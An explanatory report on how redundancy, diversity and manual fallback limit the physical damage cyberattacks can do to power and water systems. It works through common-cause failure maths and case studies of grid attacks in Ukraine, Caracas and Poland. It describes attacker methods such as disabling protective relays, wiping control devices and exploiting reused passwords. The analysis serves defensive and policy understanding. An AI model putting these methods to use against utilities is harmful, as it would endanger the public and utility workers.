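# How redundancy in distributed infrastructure limits the physical damage cyberattacks can do

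## What redundancy protects against, and what it assumes

Redundancy, in engineering, means having more units than a task needs, so that some can fail without loss of service. For example, a water utility might own three pumps when it needs only two at peak demand, or a city might have two power lines when one could carry the load. Engineers built this spare capacity into power grids, water systems and fuel networks because pumps wear out, trees fall on lines, and crews have to switch equipment off to maintain it. It also hinders a software-only attacker, meaning a person, group or AI system that acts only through computer networks and owns or controls no equipment at the site. If such an attacker stopped one of the utility's three pumps, customers wouldn't notice.

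People disagree about how much redundancy helps against a larger attack, mainly because they have different views on whether the units would fail separately or together. That depends on how utilities run their equipment.

### How a utility runs its equipment

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that run physical equipment, as opposed to the office IT that handles billing and email. NIST, the American standards institute, builds its 2023 guide to OT security around the control loop. A sensor takes a measurement, such as the water level in a tank, and sends it to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target and works out a correction, an actuator (a valve, breaker or motor) carries it out, and the loop repeats. In a water system, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer.

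Operators in a control room supervise the loops. They watch readings from every site and can change targets or switch equipment remotely. One layout in the NIST guide has a control centre that collects data from its field sites every few seconds or every minute, and a second control centre in reserve. The loops in the field handle most of the moment-to-moment control, so a pumping station that loses contact with the control room can usually carry on for a while with the last target it received.

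Protective devices should operate independently of the ordinary controls. A protective relay disconnects electrical equipment before a fault damages it, normally using its own measurements and without waiting for the control room. Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear plants have safety systems with their own sensors and valves, which shut the process down when a reading crosses a limit. Engineers used to keep these systems entirely separate from the ordinary controls, but some newer designs connect the two, and vendors now sell both functions in a single device. This is convenient for the plant but weakens the protection, since an intruder in the ordinary controls may then be able to reach the safety system too.

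Last come the crews, who can drive to a site and turn a valve by hand.

### Disruption, damage and three ways of limiting them

Disruption is the loss of a service that returns once operators restore the controls, as when a tripped breaker cuts the lights until someone resets it. Physical damage is harm to equipment, property or people that leaves something to be repaired or replaced. A washing machine with a burnt-out motor, for example, stays broken after the breaker is reset. Disruption lasts as long as the attacker can keep operators from regaining control, while damage lasts until the spare part arrives, which can take a long time for large electrical equipment.

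The common measure of scale is person-hours lost, the number of people affected multiplied by the hours without service. A three-hour power cut for 200,000 people and a 24-hour cut for 25,000 both come to 600,000 person-hours. The measure is rough, because the longer cut is probably harder on the people affected, whose food spoils and phones die.

Redundancy is easy to confuse with geographic distribution and with diversity. Setting two alarm clocks in case one fails is redundancy, but a power cut will stop both if they plug into the same socket. Replacing one with a wind-up clock adds diversity, which means varying equipment, software, settings or operators so that one weakness does not exist everywhere.

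Geographic distribution, which means spreading a system over many separate sites, limits the size of a single loss. Preventing the loss altogether requires redundancy, and that works only where one site can do another's work. Consider a rural water company that serves forty villages, each from its own well. An attacker who stops one well cuts off only that village, but the other wells cannot supply it.

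### The N-1 rule and manual fallback

Power grids have the most formal version of redundancy. Under the N-1 rule, where N is the number of elements in service, operators run the grid so that it survives the loss of any single large element, such as a generator, a line or a transformer. European Union law, as published on EUR-Lex, requires the elements still running after a loss to cope with the new situation without breaching the grid's operating limits. The same regulation allows for some overload that equipment can carry for a limited period without harm, which gives operators time to adjust the grid. According to the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*, operators must bring the grid back into line with the rule as soon as reasonably practicable after a loss, so that it can survive another.

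The rule is narrower than it sounds because the European regulation separates an "ordinary contingency", the loss of one element, from an "exceptional contingency", the simultaneous failure of several from a common cause. An attacker who opened breakers at five substations through one software flaw would cause an exceptional contingency.

American planners make a similar distinction. *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, a standard from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, requires planners to simulate the loss of one generator, line or transformer. The grid must stay stable, without a cascading failure, in which the loss spreads as one failure overloads or disconnects other equipment. With narrow exceptions, only customers served directly by the lost element may lose power.

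If a line fails, the operators adjust, and then a second line fails, planners may let some customers lose power but must still prevent a cascade. If the second line fails before the operators have adjusted, NERC classes the pair as an "extreme event". Its list of extreme events over a wide area also includes wildfires, hurricanes, the shutdown of nuclear plants because of a problem in similarly designed plants, and "a successful cyber attack". Planners must study the extreme events they expect to be worst and, where a simulation shows a cascade, evaluate ways to make it less likely or less severe, but they don't have to build a grid that can withstand it. Meeting the N-1 rule is therefore good evidence that a grid will withstand the loss of one substation, but almost no evidence that it will withstand the loss of twenty.

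Manual fallback protects against a different failure, in which the control system is lost but the pumps and breakers still work. Operators then run the equipment by hand. NIST recommends that utilities design systems to step down from full automation to an emergency mode with more operator involvement, and then to fully manual operation. Manual operation works best for slow processes, such as filling a water tank, where a crew can watch the level and open a valve. NIST acknowledges that people may be unable to match the speed and consistency that some processes need.

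Manual fallback also depends on a single pool of staff. A utility with six field crews can run six stations by hand, perhaps more if the stations are close together, but not sixty. Manual fallback therefore works best against small attacks, which spare capacity would have absorbed anyway.

### The claim and its premises

The idea that redundancy keeps the damage from cyberattacks small is more than twenty years old. In *Assessing the Risks of Cyber Terrorism, Cyber War and Other Cyber Threats*, written for a Washington think tank, James Lewis (2002) disputed the then-popular view that hackers could paralyse whole nations. Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2003) reported his argument that one-time attacks on infrastructure rarely cause significant damage. In *James Lewis*, an interview for the American public television programme Frontline, he called cyber tactics a "weapon of mass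 annoyance".

Laid out as premises, the claim goes like this:

1. A software-only attacker has to work through other people's equipment.
2. That equipment sits at many separate sites.
3. The system absorbs the loss of a few sites.
4. So large damage requires an attacker to take down many sites at once and hold them down for long.

The fourth line has recent support, at least for grids. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a 2026 report from an AI policy research organisation, estimates that a $100 billion attack would involve dozens to hundreds of targets and a blackout of about a week. But each premise holds only under certain conditions.

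The first is the most solid. An attacker with no one on site can send a pump only the commands that it will accept. Many PLCs and safety controllers also have a physical key switch, which NIST advises leaving in the "Run" position except during programming, because nobody can turn a key over a network. The weak point is that the equipment itself can be dangerous. A turbine or a pressurised vessel holds enough energy to wreck itself, and a protective device normally prevents this. NIST warns that interference with protection systems could endanger costly equipment that is hard to replace, and that interference with safety systems could endanger lives.

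The second premise is true of the physical structures but much less true of the controls. Operators of a spread-out system usually connect its parts by long-distance networks so that a few people can run everything from one place. If one server controls forty pumping stations, a physical attacker has to damage each station separately, but an intruder in the server may be able to attack all of them at once.

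Whether a system can absorb the loss of a few sites depends on which sites it loses and when. A village with only one well cannot absorb the loss of that well. A grid has less spare capacity on the hottest afternoon of the year than on a mild April night, and an attacker can time an attack for a period when spare capacity is low.

The step to the conclusion also has two gaps. First, in a tightly connected grid, a few losses can cascade into many with no further effort from the attacker. Second, keeping sites "held down for long" does not always take continued effort. An attacker who only disrupts sites has to keep fighting the operators for each one, but an attacker who breaks a large transformer can log off, because it stays out of service until it is repaired. The conclusion is only about scale, so an attack that killed twelve workers at one chemical plant would be horrific but would not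 contradict it.

### Independent failures and shared ones

The arithmetic behind redundancy is simple and very flattering to it. Suppose a station has four pumps, any one of which is enough, and each has a probability of 0.1 of failing in some period. If the failures are independent, so that one pump's failure tells an engineer nothing about the others, the probability that all four fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

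or one in ten thousand. Each extra pump makes a total failure ten times rarer.

Real units are seldom independent. In a common-cause failure, several units fail together for one shared reason. The nuclear industry did much of the early work on these failures, and *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, traces the first modelling guideline to the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. Marvin Rausand's lecture notes, *Common Cause Failures*, split the shared reason into a root cause, which explains why a unit failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the same thing happened to the others. His coupling factors include shared design, hardware, software, installers, maintenance staff and procedures, all typical of a well-run modern utility. He remarks that finding coupling factors is the same as finding similarities.

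A common-cause failure differs from a cascade, in which one unit fails and its load shifts to a neighbour and overloads it. Units that fail from a common cause may not interact at all. For example, two pressure sensors may both give wrong readings because the same technician miscalibrated them.

The usual way of putting a number on this is the beta-factor model. It divides a unit's failures into those that strike it alone and those that come from a shared cause and strike every unit. Beta (β) is the shared fraction:

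β = rate of common-cause failures ÷ rate of all failures.

Go back to the four pumps, each still failing with probability 0.1, and let a tenth of the failures come from a shared cause, so β = 0.1. The shared cause then occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and takes out all four pumps. Each pump's private failures have probability 0.09. The probability of losing all four is very nearly the sum of the two routes:

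0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09⁴ = 0.01 + 0.00007 ≈ 0.01.

That is a hundred times the first answer, from a change that left each individual pump exactly as reliable as before. Buying more pumps does not help either:

| Number of units | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 8 | 0.00000001 | 0.0100 |

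The values in the right-hand column cannot fall below 0.01, the probability of the shared cause. With three pumps, the station is already close to that limit.

A tenth is at the high end of the range engineers assume. Rausand describes the method in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, in which an engineer answers about forty yes-or-no questions about matters such as physical separation, diversity and staff training. The answers give a β between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for valves or breakers. Even at 0.5%, the chance that all four pumps fail is about six times what it would be if their failures were independent. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a software vendor's tutorial, gives the example of two computer disks that hold identical data and sit in the same hot spot, where 8 of every 100 disk failures are overheating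 failures that destroy both.

The model is crude. It assumes that a shared cause hits every unit or none, whereas damp air in a room full of gas detectors will ruin some of them this month and others much later. It also holds the total failure rate fixed, so when an engineer reduces β by installing more varied equipment, the calculation counts the avoided shared failures as independent ones. For cyberattacks, the main problem is where β comes from.

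### Why an attacker looks for what the sites share

Engineers estimate β, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, from experience with accidents such as those caused by damp, heat and careless calibration. If β is a tenth, most of the accidental failures at a station will not have a shared cause. An intelligent attacker, however, chooses which failures to cause. If one route stops one pump and another stops four for about the same work, the attacker will always take the second.

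In the model, this means setting β to 1. If an attack on the shared weakness succeeds with probability 0.1, all four pumps fail with probability 0.1, so the three spares provide no protection against it. That probability is a thousand times what it would be if the pumps failed independently.

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) reported that security specialists often argued that redundancy without diversity is useless against a systematic attack, and that diversity itself is of doubtful value. They still defended a probabilistic approach and concluded that some basic lessons from reliability apply to security. That seems right, because a defender does not know which flaws an attacker will find or how long the search will take, and probability is the ordinary way of reasoning about that kind of ignorance. However, the accident-based value of β does not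 carry over. NIST notes that control systems usually have a lot of redundancy built in, but that it "may not be a sufficient countermeasure in the face of a malicious attack". For example, a backup control centre is excellent protection against a fire in the main one, but very little protection against an intruder if both run the same software with the same passwords.

Still, a shared flaw gets an attacker less than the β = 1 calculation suggests. Two water plants may have the same model of PLC and run quite different programs on it, with different pumps attached and different networks in front. The flaw opens the door at both. Doing something harmful once inside may take separate study at each. A simple cost model, offered purely as an illustration, keeps the two kinds of work apart:

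total effort = (effort per distinct design × number of designs) + (effort per site × number of sites).

Take 100 sites and suppose, with invented figures, that each distinct design costs the attacker 1,000 hours to understand.

| Total effort for 100 sites | 1 design | 10 designs | 100 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours per site | 2,000 hours | 11,000 hours | 101,000 hours |
| 500 hours per site | 51,000 hours | 60,000 hours | 150,000 hours |

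In the top row, almost all the protection comes from diversity, because attacking a hundred different designs takes fifty times as much effort as attacking one. The number of sites adds little protection, since each extra site takes little effort to attack. In the bottom row, most of the protection comes from the number of sites, and full diversity only triples the attacker's effort. Geographic distribution therefore protects a system to the extent that each additional site requires more effort from the attacker. Anything that automates the repetitive work, including an AI agent, moves a system from the bottom row towards the top. A control server or a supplier's update service that reaches all hundred sites nearly eliminates the per-site effort.

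The model leaves out time and discovery. An attacker has to keep working to hold a site down while its operators try to restore it, and each site entered is another chance of being noticed. If the chance of discovery were 2% per site, an attacker would get through fifty sites unnoticed only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). This calculation also assumes independence, in this case between the chances of discovery at different sites. If one contractor monitors all fifty sites with the same tool, an attacker who evades it at one site will probably evade it at the others.

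### Other explanations for the small damage so far

Cyberattacks on infrastructure have so far done modest harm compared with storms and accidents. GovAI estimates that its $100 billion blackout scenario would be roughly ten thousand times as large as the most disruptive grid cyberattack on record. Redundancy could explain the gap, but so could three other factors, and all of them may be true together. The distinction matters because redundancy would still limit the damage from a more skilled or more reckless attacker, while the other factors would not.

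One explanation is that the states with the best hackers may already be able to do far more damage but choose not to. GovAI considers this likely enough that it calls the effect of better AI tools on such states unclear, because the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back outside open conflict, and better tools would not remove it. If restraint is the explanation, intruders should be found inside control systems doing no damage, and attacks should become destructive when a war starts.

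Another explanation is that attackers lack engineering knowledge. Breaking into a substation's computer and knowing which breakers to open, and in what order, are different skills, and few people have both. If this explanation is right, attackers should often reach the controls but cause only a nuisance where they could have caused damage. Better AI threatens this barrier more directly than the others, because a model can supply knowledge that a criminal group lacks. GovAI doubts that any single missing skill is the bottleneck for the largest attacks, and points to the work of coordinating many skills against many targets. This overlaps with the redundancy explanation, since coordination is hard because there are many targets.

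The last possible explanation is luck. An attack may fail because the malicious program had a bug or because an operator happened to be looking at the right screen. Luck is hard to rule out with so few cases. Even if attackers had made thirty serious attempts at a catastrophe and all had failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. Stronger evidence for redundancy would come from cases in which the attacker clearly meant harm, knew the equipment and took control of several sites, but the service still held up.

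## Power cuts in Ukraine and Venezuela

Ukraine has the clearest cases of attackers who meant harm, knew the equipment and took control of several sites at once. Hackers cut power there in December 2015, December 2016 and October 2022, and Ukrainian defenders stopped another attempt in April 2022. Governments and security firms attribute all four to Russian military intelligence, and mostly to a group within it that researchers call Sandworm. Power returned within a day after each successful attack.

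### December 2015: dozens of substations in one afternoon

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies, which carry power from the high-voltage grid to homes and businesses. They remotely operated the companies' control screens and opened breakers at many substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. According to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the American government's team for industrial cyber incidents, the three attacks came within 30 minutes of each other. The investigators relied on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations and could not check the technical evidence themselves.

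Reports agree that about 225,000 customers lost power. A customer is an account, usually a household, so the number of people affected was probably two or three times higher. Reports differ on other details, including the number of substations affected. The attackers took at least 27 offline, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute. The analysts suspected that the true number was higher, and it must have been, because one of the three companies, Kyivoblenergo, reported 30 on its own. *Effectiveness of SCADA System Security Used Within Critical Infrastructure* (2020) puts the number at more than 50. Kyivoblenergo's outage lasted three hours, and the longest lasted about six.

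The attackers also tried to slow the repair. They erased control-room computers, jammed a call centre with thousands of calls, and arranged for the backup power in at least one company's own buildings to fail. They also ruined the small communication devices that connect the control rooms to the substations, which E-ISAC and SANS call "blowing the bridges". This counts as physical damage because the companies could not repair the devices, but the devices were inexpensive. The breakers, lines and transformers still worked, so technicians drove to the substations and restored power by hand.

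The electricity came back within hours, but the automation took much longer. Two months after the attack, ICS-CERT reported that all three companies were still running "under constrained operations". A storm in those two months would presumably have been harder to deal with than usual, because the control rooms had lost some of their remote control of the grid.

The three companies used different control systems, but this did little to stop the attack, because the attackers had been inside the networks for more than six months and had time to learn to operate each one. The communication devices in the field seem to have been more alike, since the same malicious software disabled them at several sites. E-ISAC and SANS also point out that these companies were attractive targets because they had automated so much, and this kind of attack can't open breakers that must be operated by hand.

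Spare capacity didn't prevent the outage either. Distribution networks often feed a street from only one side, so the street loses power when the substation does. Spare capacity helps more when a generator is lost. World Israel News' *Iranian hackers shut down UK power plant for days* (2026), which draws on British press reports, describes an attack that forced a small British generator offline for four days in July 2026 without affecting the country's wider supply.

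Manual fallback limited the effect of the 2015 attack, and it worked better than the number of crews would suggest. Kyivoblenergo restored thirty substations in about three hours. A crew could close the breakers at one substation and then drive to the next, whereas running a substation by hand for weeks keeps a crew at one site. A company with longer distances or fewer technicians would have taken longer. E-ISAC and SANS rated the attack's effect on Ukraine's power system as a whole as low, although the companies would probably have called it critical.

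They also suggested that a utility could restrict each operator's workstation to one part of the network, so that an intruder who takes over the "east" workstation cannot open breakers in the west. The substations were already far apart, but the control software had made them all reachable from a single workstation.

### December 2016: an attempt to make the repair do the damage

The next attack hit a single but much more important site. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a malicious program opened every breaker at a transmission substation north of Kyiv owned by Ukrenergo, the national grid operator. The program, which security firms call Industroyer or CrashOverride, ran without a human operator once launched. About a fifth of Kyiv's residents lost power, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024),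 a university account of laboratory work on the program. Ukrenergo's staff restored power a little over an hour later.

For a long time, the attack seemed like a lot of effort for a very short blackout. There was also some doubt that the program had caused it. E-ISAC and SANS's *Modular ICS Malware* (2017) rated the connection only "possibly true" because Ukrenergo had not confirmed finding the program on its systems.

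Joe Slowik, an analyst at the industrial security firm Dragos, offered a better explanation in 2019. Dragos had obtained Ukrenergo's network logs, which let it put the attackers' steps in order. According to *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (Greenberg, 2019), the program first cut the power. An hour later it disabled the station's computers, so staff could no longer see the state of their equipment. Then it tried to disable four of the station's protective relays.

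Slowik thought the attackers wanted the engineers to rush. With their screens dead and part of the capital without power, staff would restore it by hand, unaware that the relays had stopped protecting the station. A surge could then have wrecked a transformer or a line and perhaps injured someone, and Slowik thought the outage could have lasted months. This was plausible, because engineers at Idaho National Laboratory had shown in 2007 that digital commands alone could destroy a 27-ton diesel generator.

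The attack on the relays failed mostly because the attackers made mistakes. They sent the commands meant for the relays to the wrong network addresses. According to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*, they had also aimed at hundreds of control devices and reached far fewer. When the UC Santa Cruz researchers ran the program against different makes of equipment, it worked on some and failed on others because of its bugs. Ukrenergo's speed may have helped too, since its engineers may have restored power before that attack began.

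The logs show the order of events, and the program included a component for disabling relays, so the attackers almost certainly tried to switch off protection. It is much less clear whether the station would have been damaged if they had succeeded. Dragos did not have a full picture of Ukrenergo's safety systems, and Greenberg notes that backup relays, a form of redundancy, might have prevented a disaster. Because of the bug, the attack never tested them.

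The case also complicates manual fallback. In 2015, sending people to close breakers ended the attack. In 2016, the attackers seem to have counted on people closing breakers. Sergio Caltagirone, then head of threat intelligence at Dragos, said, "It's the response that ultimately harms you." Checking every relay before restoring power is the obvious precaution, but it takes time, and operators will want to skip it during a blackout. Restoring power quickly is still right after an ordinary fault, but it may be dangerous after an attack.

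The rest of Ukraine's grid survived the loss of the substation without a cascading failure. This may be partly because the attack opened every breaker at once. The UC Santa Cruz team found that doing so disrupts the wider grid less than one might expect, because it removes supply and demand together and leaves the remainder roughly in balance. Disconnecting supply and demand unevenly could cause more trouble, so the grid's survival in 2016 is only modest evidence that it would survive a better-planned attack on the same station.

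### The two attacks of 2022

Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and in April hackers tried to black out part of Ukraine with a new version of the 2016 program. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from an American programme that studies attacks on industrial systems, describes the target as a regional energy provider. Ukrainian response teams found and stopped the intruders. According to *Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructures* (2022), two million people could have lost power. UC Santa Cruz lists the attack among those that caused local blackouts but gives no size or duration for the outage, and its account is hard to reconcile with the other two.

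The new version had fewer bugs, but the attackers had written specific targets into it, so it would have done nothing at another company. Each extra site would have meant more work, because they would have had to study its network and adapt the program to it. The April 2022 attack failed because it was detected, so it doesn't show how the grid would have coped.

The October attack did cut the power. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023), in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, an investigation by Google's security arm Mandiant, trace the intrusion to June 2022 or earlier. On 10 October the intruders used the victim's own outdated control software to switch off substations. Russia began several days of missile strikes on infrastructure across Ukraine at the same time, and the victim's city was among the targets. On 12 October the intruders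 erased computers in the victim's office network but left the control system alone, which Mandiant took as a possible sign that the hackers had not coordinated with one another.

The outage lasted less than a day, according to SC Media's *Ukraine's power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last year*. Mandiant did not publish the victim's name or the number of people affected. The hackers may have had their tool ready three weeks early and waited for the missiles, but Proska and colleagues say they lack the evidence to link the cyberattack to the missile strikes. John Hultquist, Mandiant's chief analyst, thought the purpose was psychological. That seems plausible, because residents already under missile fire would have had trouble telling whether missiles or hackers had cut their power.

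### Why Russia uses missiles for lasting damage

The Ukrainian attacks look small in person-hours lost. The table assumes 2.5 people per customer and a population of three million for Kyiv.

| Attack | People without power | Duration | Person-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | about 560,000 | 3 to 6 hours | 1.7 to 3.4 million |
| December 2016 | about 600,000 | 75 minutes | 0.75 million |
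| April 2022 (stopped) | up to 2 million | 6 hours, if repairs had been as slow as in 2015 | 12 million, had it worked |
| October 2022 | unknown | less than a day | unknown |

An air raid that left a million people without power for one day would cause 24 million person-hours of outage. That is six to ten times the total from the 2015 and 2016 cyberattacks combined, and twice what the April 2022 cyberattack might have caused. Russian missiles and drones have cut power to a million or more Ukrainians many times since October 2022. The person-hours from each raid understate the difference, because the strikes also destroy power stations and transformers. The grid then runs short of electricity for months, and operators ration it even on days without attacks.

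The hackers spent longer preparing the 2016 attack in Ukraine than the 2015 one, but caused a shorter outage. Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), counts 19 months of work for the six-hour outage of 2015 and 31 months for the 75-minute outage of 2016. Each month of preparation therefore produced about 19 minutes of blackout in 2015 and about two and a half in 2016.

A missile also bypasses most of what protected Ukraine from the hackers. Relays can't stop it, and repair crews can't restore power through a burnt-out transformer by closing a breaker. The people who launch it don't need to know which control software the substation runs. Geographic distribution still helps because the attacker needs another missile for each site, but unlike a hacker, the attacker doesn't have to keep the site offline afterwards.

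In an interview for *The Cyberwar That Never Arrived* (Angwin, 2022), Maschmeyer compared the grid attacks with a 2017 explosion at a Ukrainian ammunition depot that by one estimate did $800 million of damage. Ukrainian investigators, he said, concluded that a few people had bribed a guard and set the place on fire, though press reports at the time mentioned a possible drone. He said no cyber sabotage had come close to that much damage. This is true of physical destruction but not of financial losses, since he also put the worldwide cost of NotPetya, a data-destroying program that spread out of Ukraine in 2017, at around $10 billion.

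The war is also a test of whether cyberattacks have done little damage because attackers held back. As far as is publicly known, Russia's cyberattacks on the grid did not become much more destructive once it was openly bombing power stations. Proska and colleagues describe the 2022 attacks as having fewer destructive components than those of 2015 and 2016. So fear of escalation can hardly explain the limited damage.

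Another reading is that a military with plenty of missiles has little need to spend two years preparing a cyberattack on a transformer it can hit tomorrow, and so may never have put its best hackers on the job. If so, the war shows which weapon is easier to use for a state that has both. It is much weaker evidence about a state or criminal group that has no missiles or wants to do damage without starting a war.

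### Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer has a general theory of why cyber operations disappoint the people who order them. Hackers work secretly through somebody else's system, and both the secrecy and the dependence on that system take effort to keep up. He argues that this limits three things:

- speed, the time from starting an operation to producing an effect;
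- intensity, which combines how severe the effect is on each target with how many targets it reaches;
- control, meaning control over both the system and the consequences.

Hackers who gain speed, severity or control tend to lose some of the others. Those who hurry have less time to study the target, so they have less effect and make more mistakes. Those who want a severe effect need longer, and the longer they stay, the more likely someone is to find them. Maschmeyer tested this on five Russian operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, choosing that conflict because it should have favoured the attackers. Russia had skilled hackers, spies inside Ukrainian institutions, and years to practise on industrial plants that often ran on Russian technology.

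The first two attacks on Ukraine's grid fit quite well with the idea that more ambitious attacks are slower and harder to control. In 2016 the attackers took a year longer than in 2015 and aimed for a more severe effect, but their tool misfired and they lost control of the station after 75 minutes.

The October 2022 attack fits Maschmeyer's theory less well. Mandiant thinks the hackers may have developed the part that cut the power in as little as two months, and the whole intrusion seems to have taken about four, down from 31 months of preparation earlier. As the theory predicts, the faster attack was less intense, without the relay sabotage of 2016, but it still cut the power. Hackers who become more skilled can attack both faster and with more effect than before, even if they still have to give up some of one to get more of the other. Maschmeyer's trade-off could therefore still exist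 in five years but limit hackers less. Better tools, including AI, would matter mainly by letting them give up less intensity for the same speed.

Maschmeyer's measures also have problems. One of his four signs of poor control is how quickly the victim undoes the effect. In 2015 that took six hours, because Ukrainian technicians could drive to the substations and close the breakers. The same attack on a utility that no longer had such technicians might have lasted days, and by Maschmeyer's measure the hackers would then have had better control. So part of the weakness he attributes to hacking comes from the defenders' ability to recover. He also rates the 2015 attack as "high" in scale compared with other cyber operations, whereas E-ISAC and SANS rated its effect on the Ukrainian system as "low" compared with a national grid.

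Jason Healey (2022) objected in Lawfare, a national security site, that the theory's conclusion that cyber operations have limited use ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that they can be useful in many settings but tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. The Ukrainian grid attacks support this narrower claim, since Russia relied on missiles in the winter of 2022, when the goal was urgent.

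### Caracas, 3 January 2026

In the early hours of 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Much of the city went dark during the raid. American officials have been vaguer on the record about the cause than the many people who have since blamed hackers. IT-Online's *Cyberattack probably took out Caracas power* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the lights were largely off "due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had helped to clear a path for the incoming forces but gave no details of how, according to Newsit's *Βενεζουέλα* (2026), a Greek news report. Cyber Command said only that it was proud to support the operation, and none of the three explicitly said that a cyberattack had cut the power.

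The firmer claim comes from anonymous American officials who spoke to the New York Times. *Cómo fue el ciberataque de Estados Unidos en Venezuela*, a summary of that story in the Chilean newspaper La Tercera, says that a cyber operation caused the blackout and that the Pentagon had made sure the power could come back quickly. Most residents lost electricity for only a few minutes, but neighbourhoods near the base where the Americans seized Maduro lost it for up to 36 hours. The officials reported no deaths from the blackout, which came while most people were asleep. Most hospitals had generators because the city was used to power cuts.

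Some independent evidence supports a deliberate and fairly precise cut. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet connections, recorded a loss of connectivity in parts of Caracas that matched the power cuts. Its founder, Alp Toker, said that if cyberattacks had contributed, they would have been targeted ones that did not affect the wider network. Other specialists noted that, unlike Venezuela's routine failures, the cut was abrupt and concentrated in certain districts, and power was quickly restored. All of this would also fit physical sabotage of a few well-chosen substations, except perhaps the speed of the repair.

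American aircraft were bombing the city at the time, so physical damage may well have caused at least part of the outage. Zonouz (2026), in *Hacking the Grid*, rules this out and attributes the blackout to manipulation of control systems alone, but offers no evidence. The best lead pointing to physical damage is Cubaperiodistas' *El ciberespacio como campo de batalla* (2026), an article published by the Cuban journalists' union, which is hostile to the United States. It cites statements by Corpoelec, Venezuela's state electricity company, that named particular substations and lines as affected, including a 69-kilovolt site called Panamericana and a 4.8-kilovolt site called Escuela Militar ("military school"). The article describes the attack as a mixture of physical action, electronic warfare and hacking.

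A mixture of cyber and physical attack would explain why power returned within minutes in some areas but took 36 hours around a military base. The quick return suggests that someone opened breakers and closed them again, while the long outage suggests either broken equipment or an attacker who wanted that district to stay dark. The short outage elsewhere is weak evidence of how well the Venezuelan grid could resist a hostile intruder, because, according to the officials, the Americans had planned for a quick recovery. The attackers also had helicopters and troops on the ground, so they were not relying on software alone. An engineer's inspection of the equipment at Panamericana and Escuela Militar would probably settle how much of the blackout was physical.

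## Poland, December 2025: wind farms, solar farms and two heat plants

The attacks in Ukraine went through substations and control rooms that serve whole districts. In Poland, on 29 December 2025, attackers broke into about 30 much smaller sites, all wind or solar farms, and two plants that heat homes. They ruined control equipment at the farms and stopped a turbine at one of the heat plants, but no household lost electricity or heat. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, later gave an unusually detailed account, so the attack is a good case for studying whether many small generators are harder to knock out than a few large ones.

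### How a farm connects to the grid

A wind or solar farm sends its electricity to a small substation, where a transformer raises the voltage to 110 kilovolts for the local network. The substation is usually unstaffed, and the distribution operator, which runs the local network, monitors and controls it remotely through an industrial computer called a remote terminal unit. According to CERT Polska's January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the substation also has protective relays, a computer that displays the state of the equipment, and main and backup links to the operator. A firewall filters outside traffic and lets maintenance staff log in remotely.

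The operator needs the link to monitor the farm and intervene, but the turbines can keep generating without it, as they did in Germany in 2022 when an attack cut the satellite connection to thousands of them.

### What the attackers broke

The attack on the farms came during snowstorms and low temperatures. At each site the attackers went from device to device, apparently with partly automated tools, and damaged whatever they could log in to. They loaded corrupted software onto some remote terminal units, making them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. They erased some display computers and changed the settings of communication devices so that technicians would take longer to restore them. At two sites they also disabled protective relays.

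The distribution operators lost contact with at least 30 farms, but the farms kept generating. Dragos, which helped with the response, found that the attackers had disabled some equipment "beyond repair", according to The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland’s power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says*. This was physical damage, but modest, like the ruined communication devices in Ukraine in 2015. The relays are more worrying, because a farm that generates without a working relay has less protection if a fault occurs. The attackers near Kyiv in 2016 also tried to disable relays but failed.

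CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to risk an interruption in generation, but none occurred. Dragos could not tell whether they had tried to send operating commands or had only wanted to cut communications, and noted that taking control would have required detailed knowledge of how the systems were set up. It also thought the attack looked opportunistic and rushed, according to The Hacker News. The attackers probably broke the devices because that was quicker than learning to use them.

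Redundancy did not affect the outcome at the farms, because the grid lost no generation and had nothing to replace. Losing remote control might have mattered more on a sunny spring weekend, when solar output is high, demand is low, and operators sometimes have to order farms to produce less.

### Different owners, same passwords

The farms were in different places and had different owners, but the attackers could use the same method at each one. Every site had the same make of firewall, which could be reached from the internet and required only a password to log in. According to CERT Polska, companies in the industry commonly reuse the same accounts and passwords at many facilities, so one stolen password could have given access to several farms. Behind the firewall, many of the devices still had the passwords set by the manufacturer or installer.

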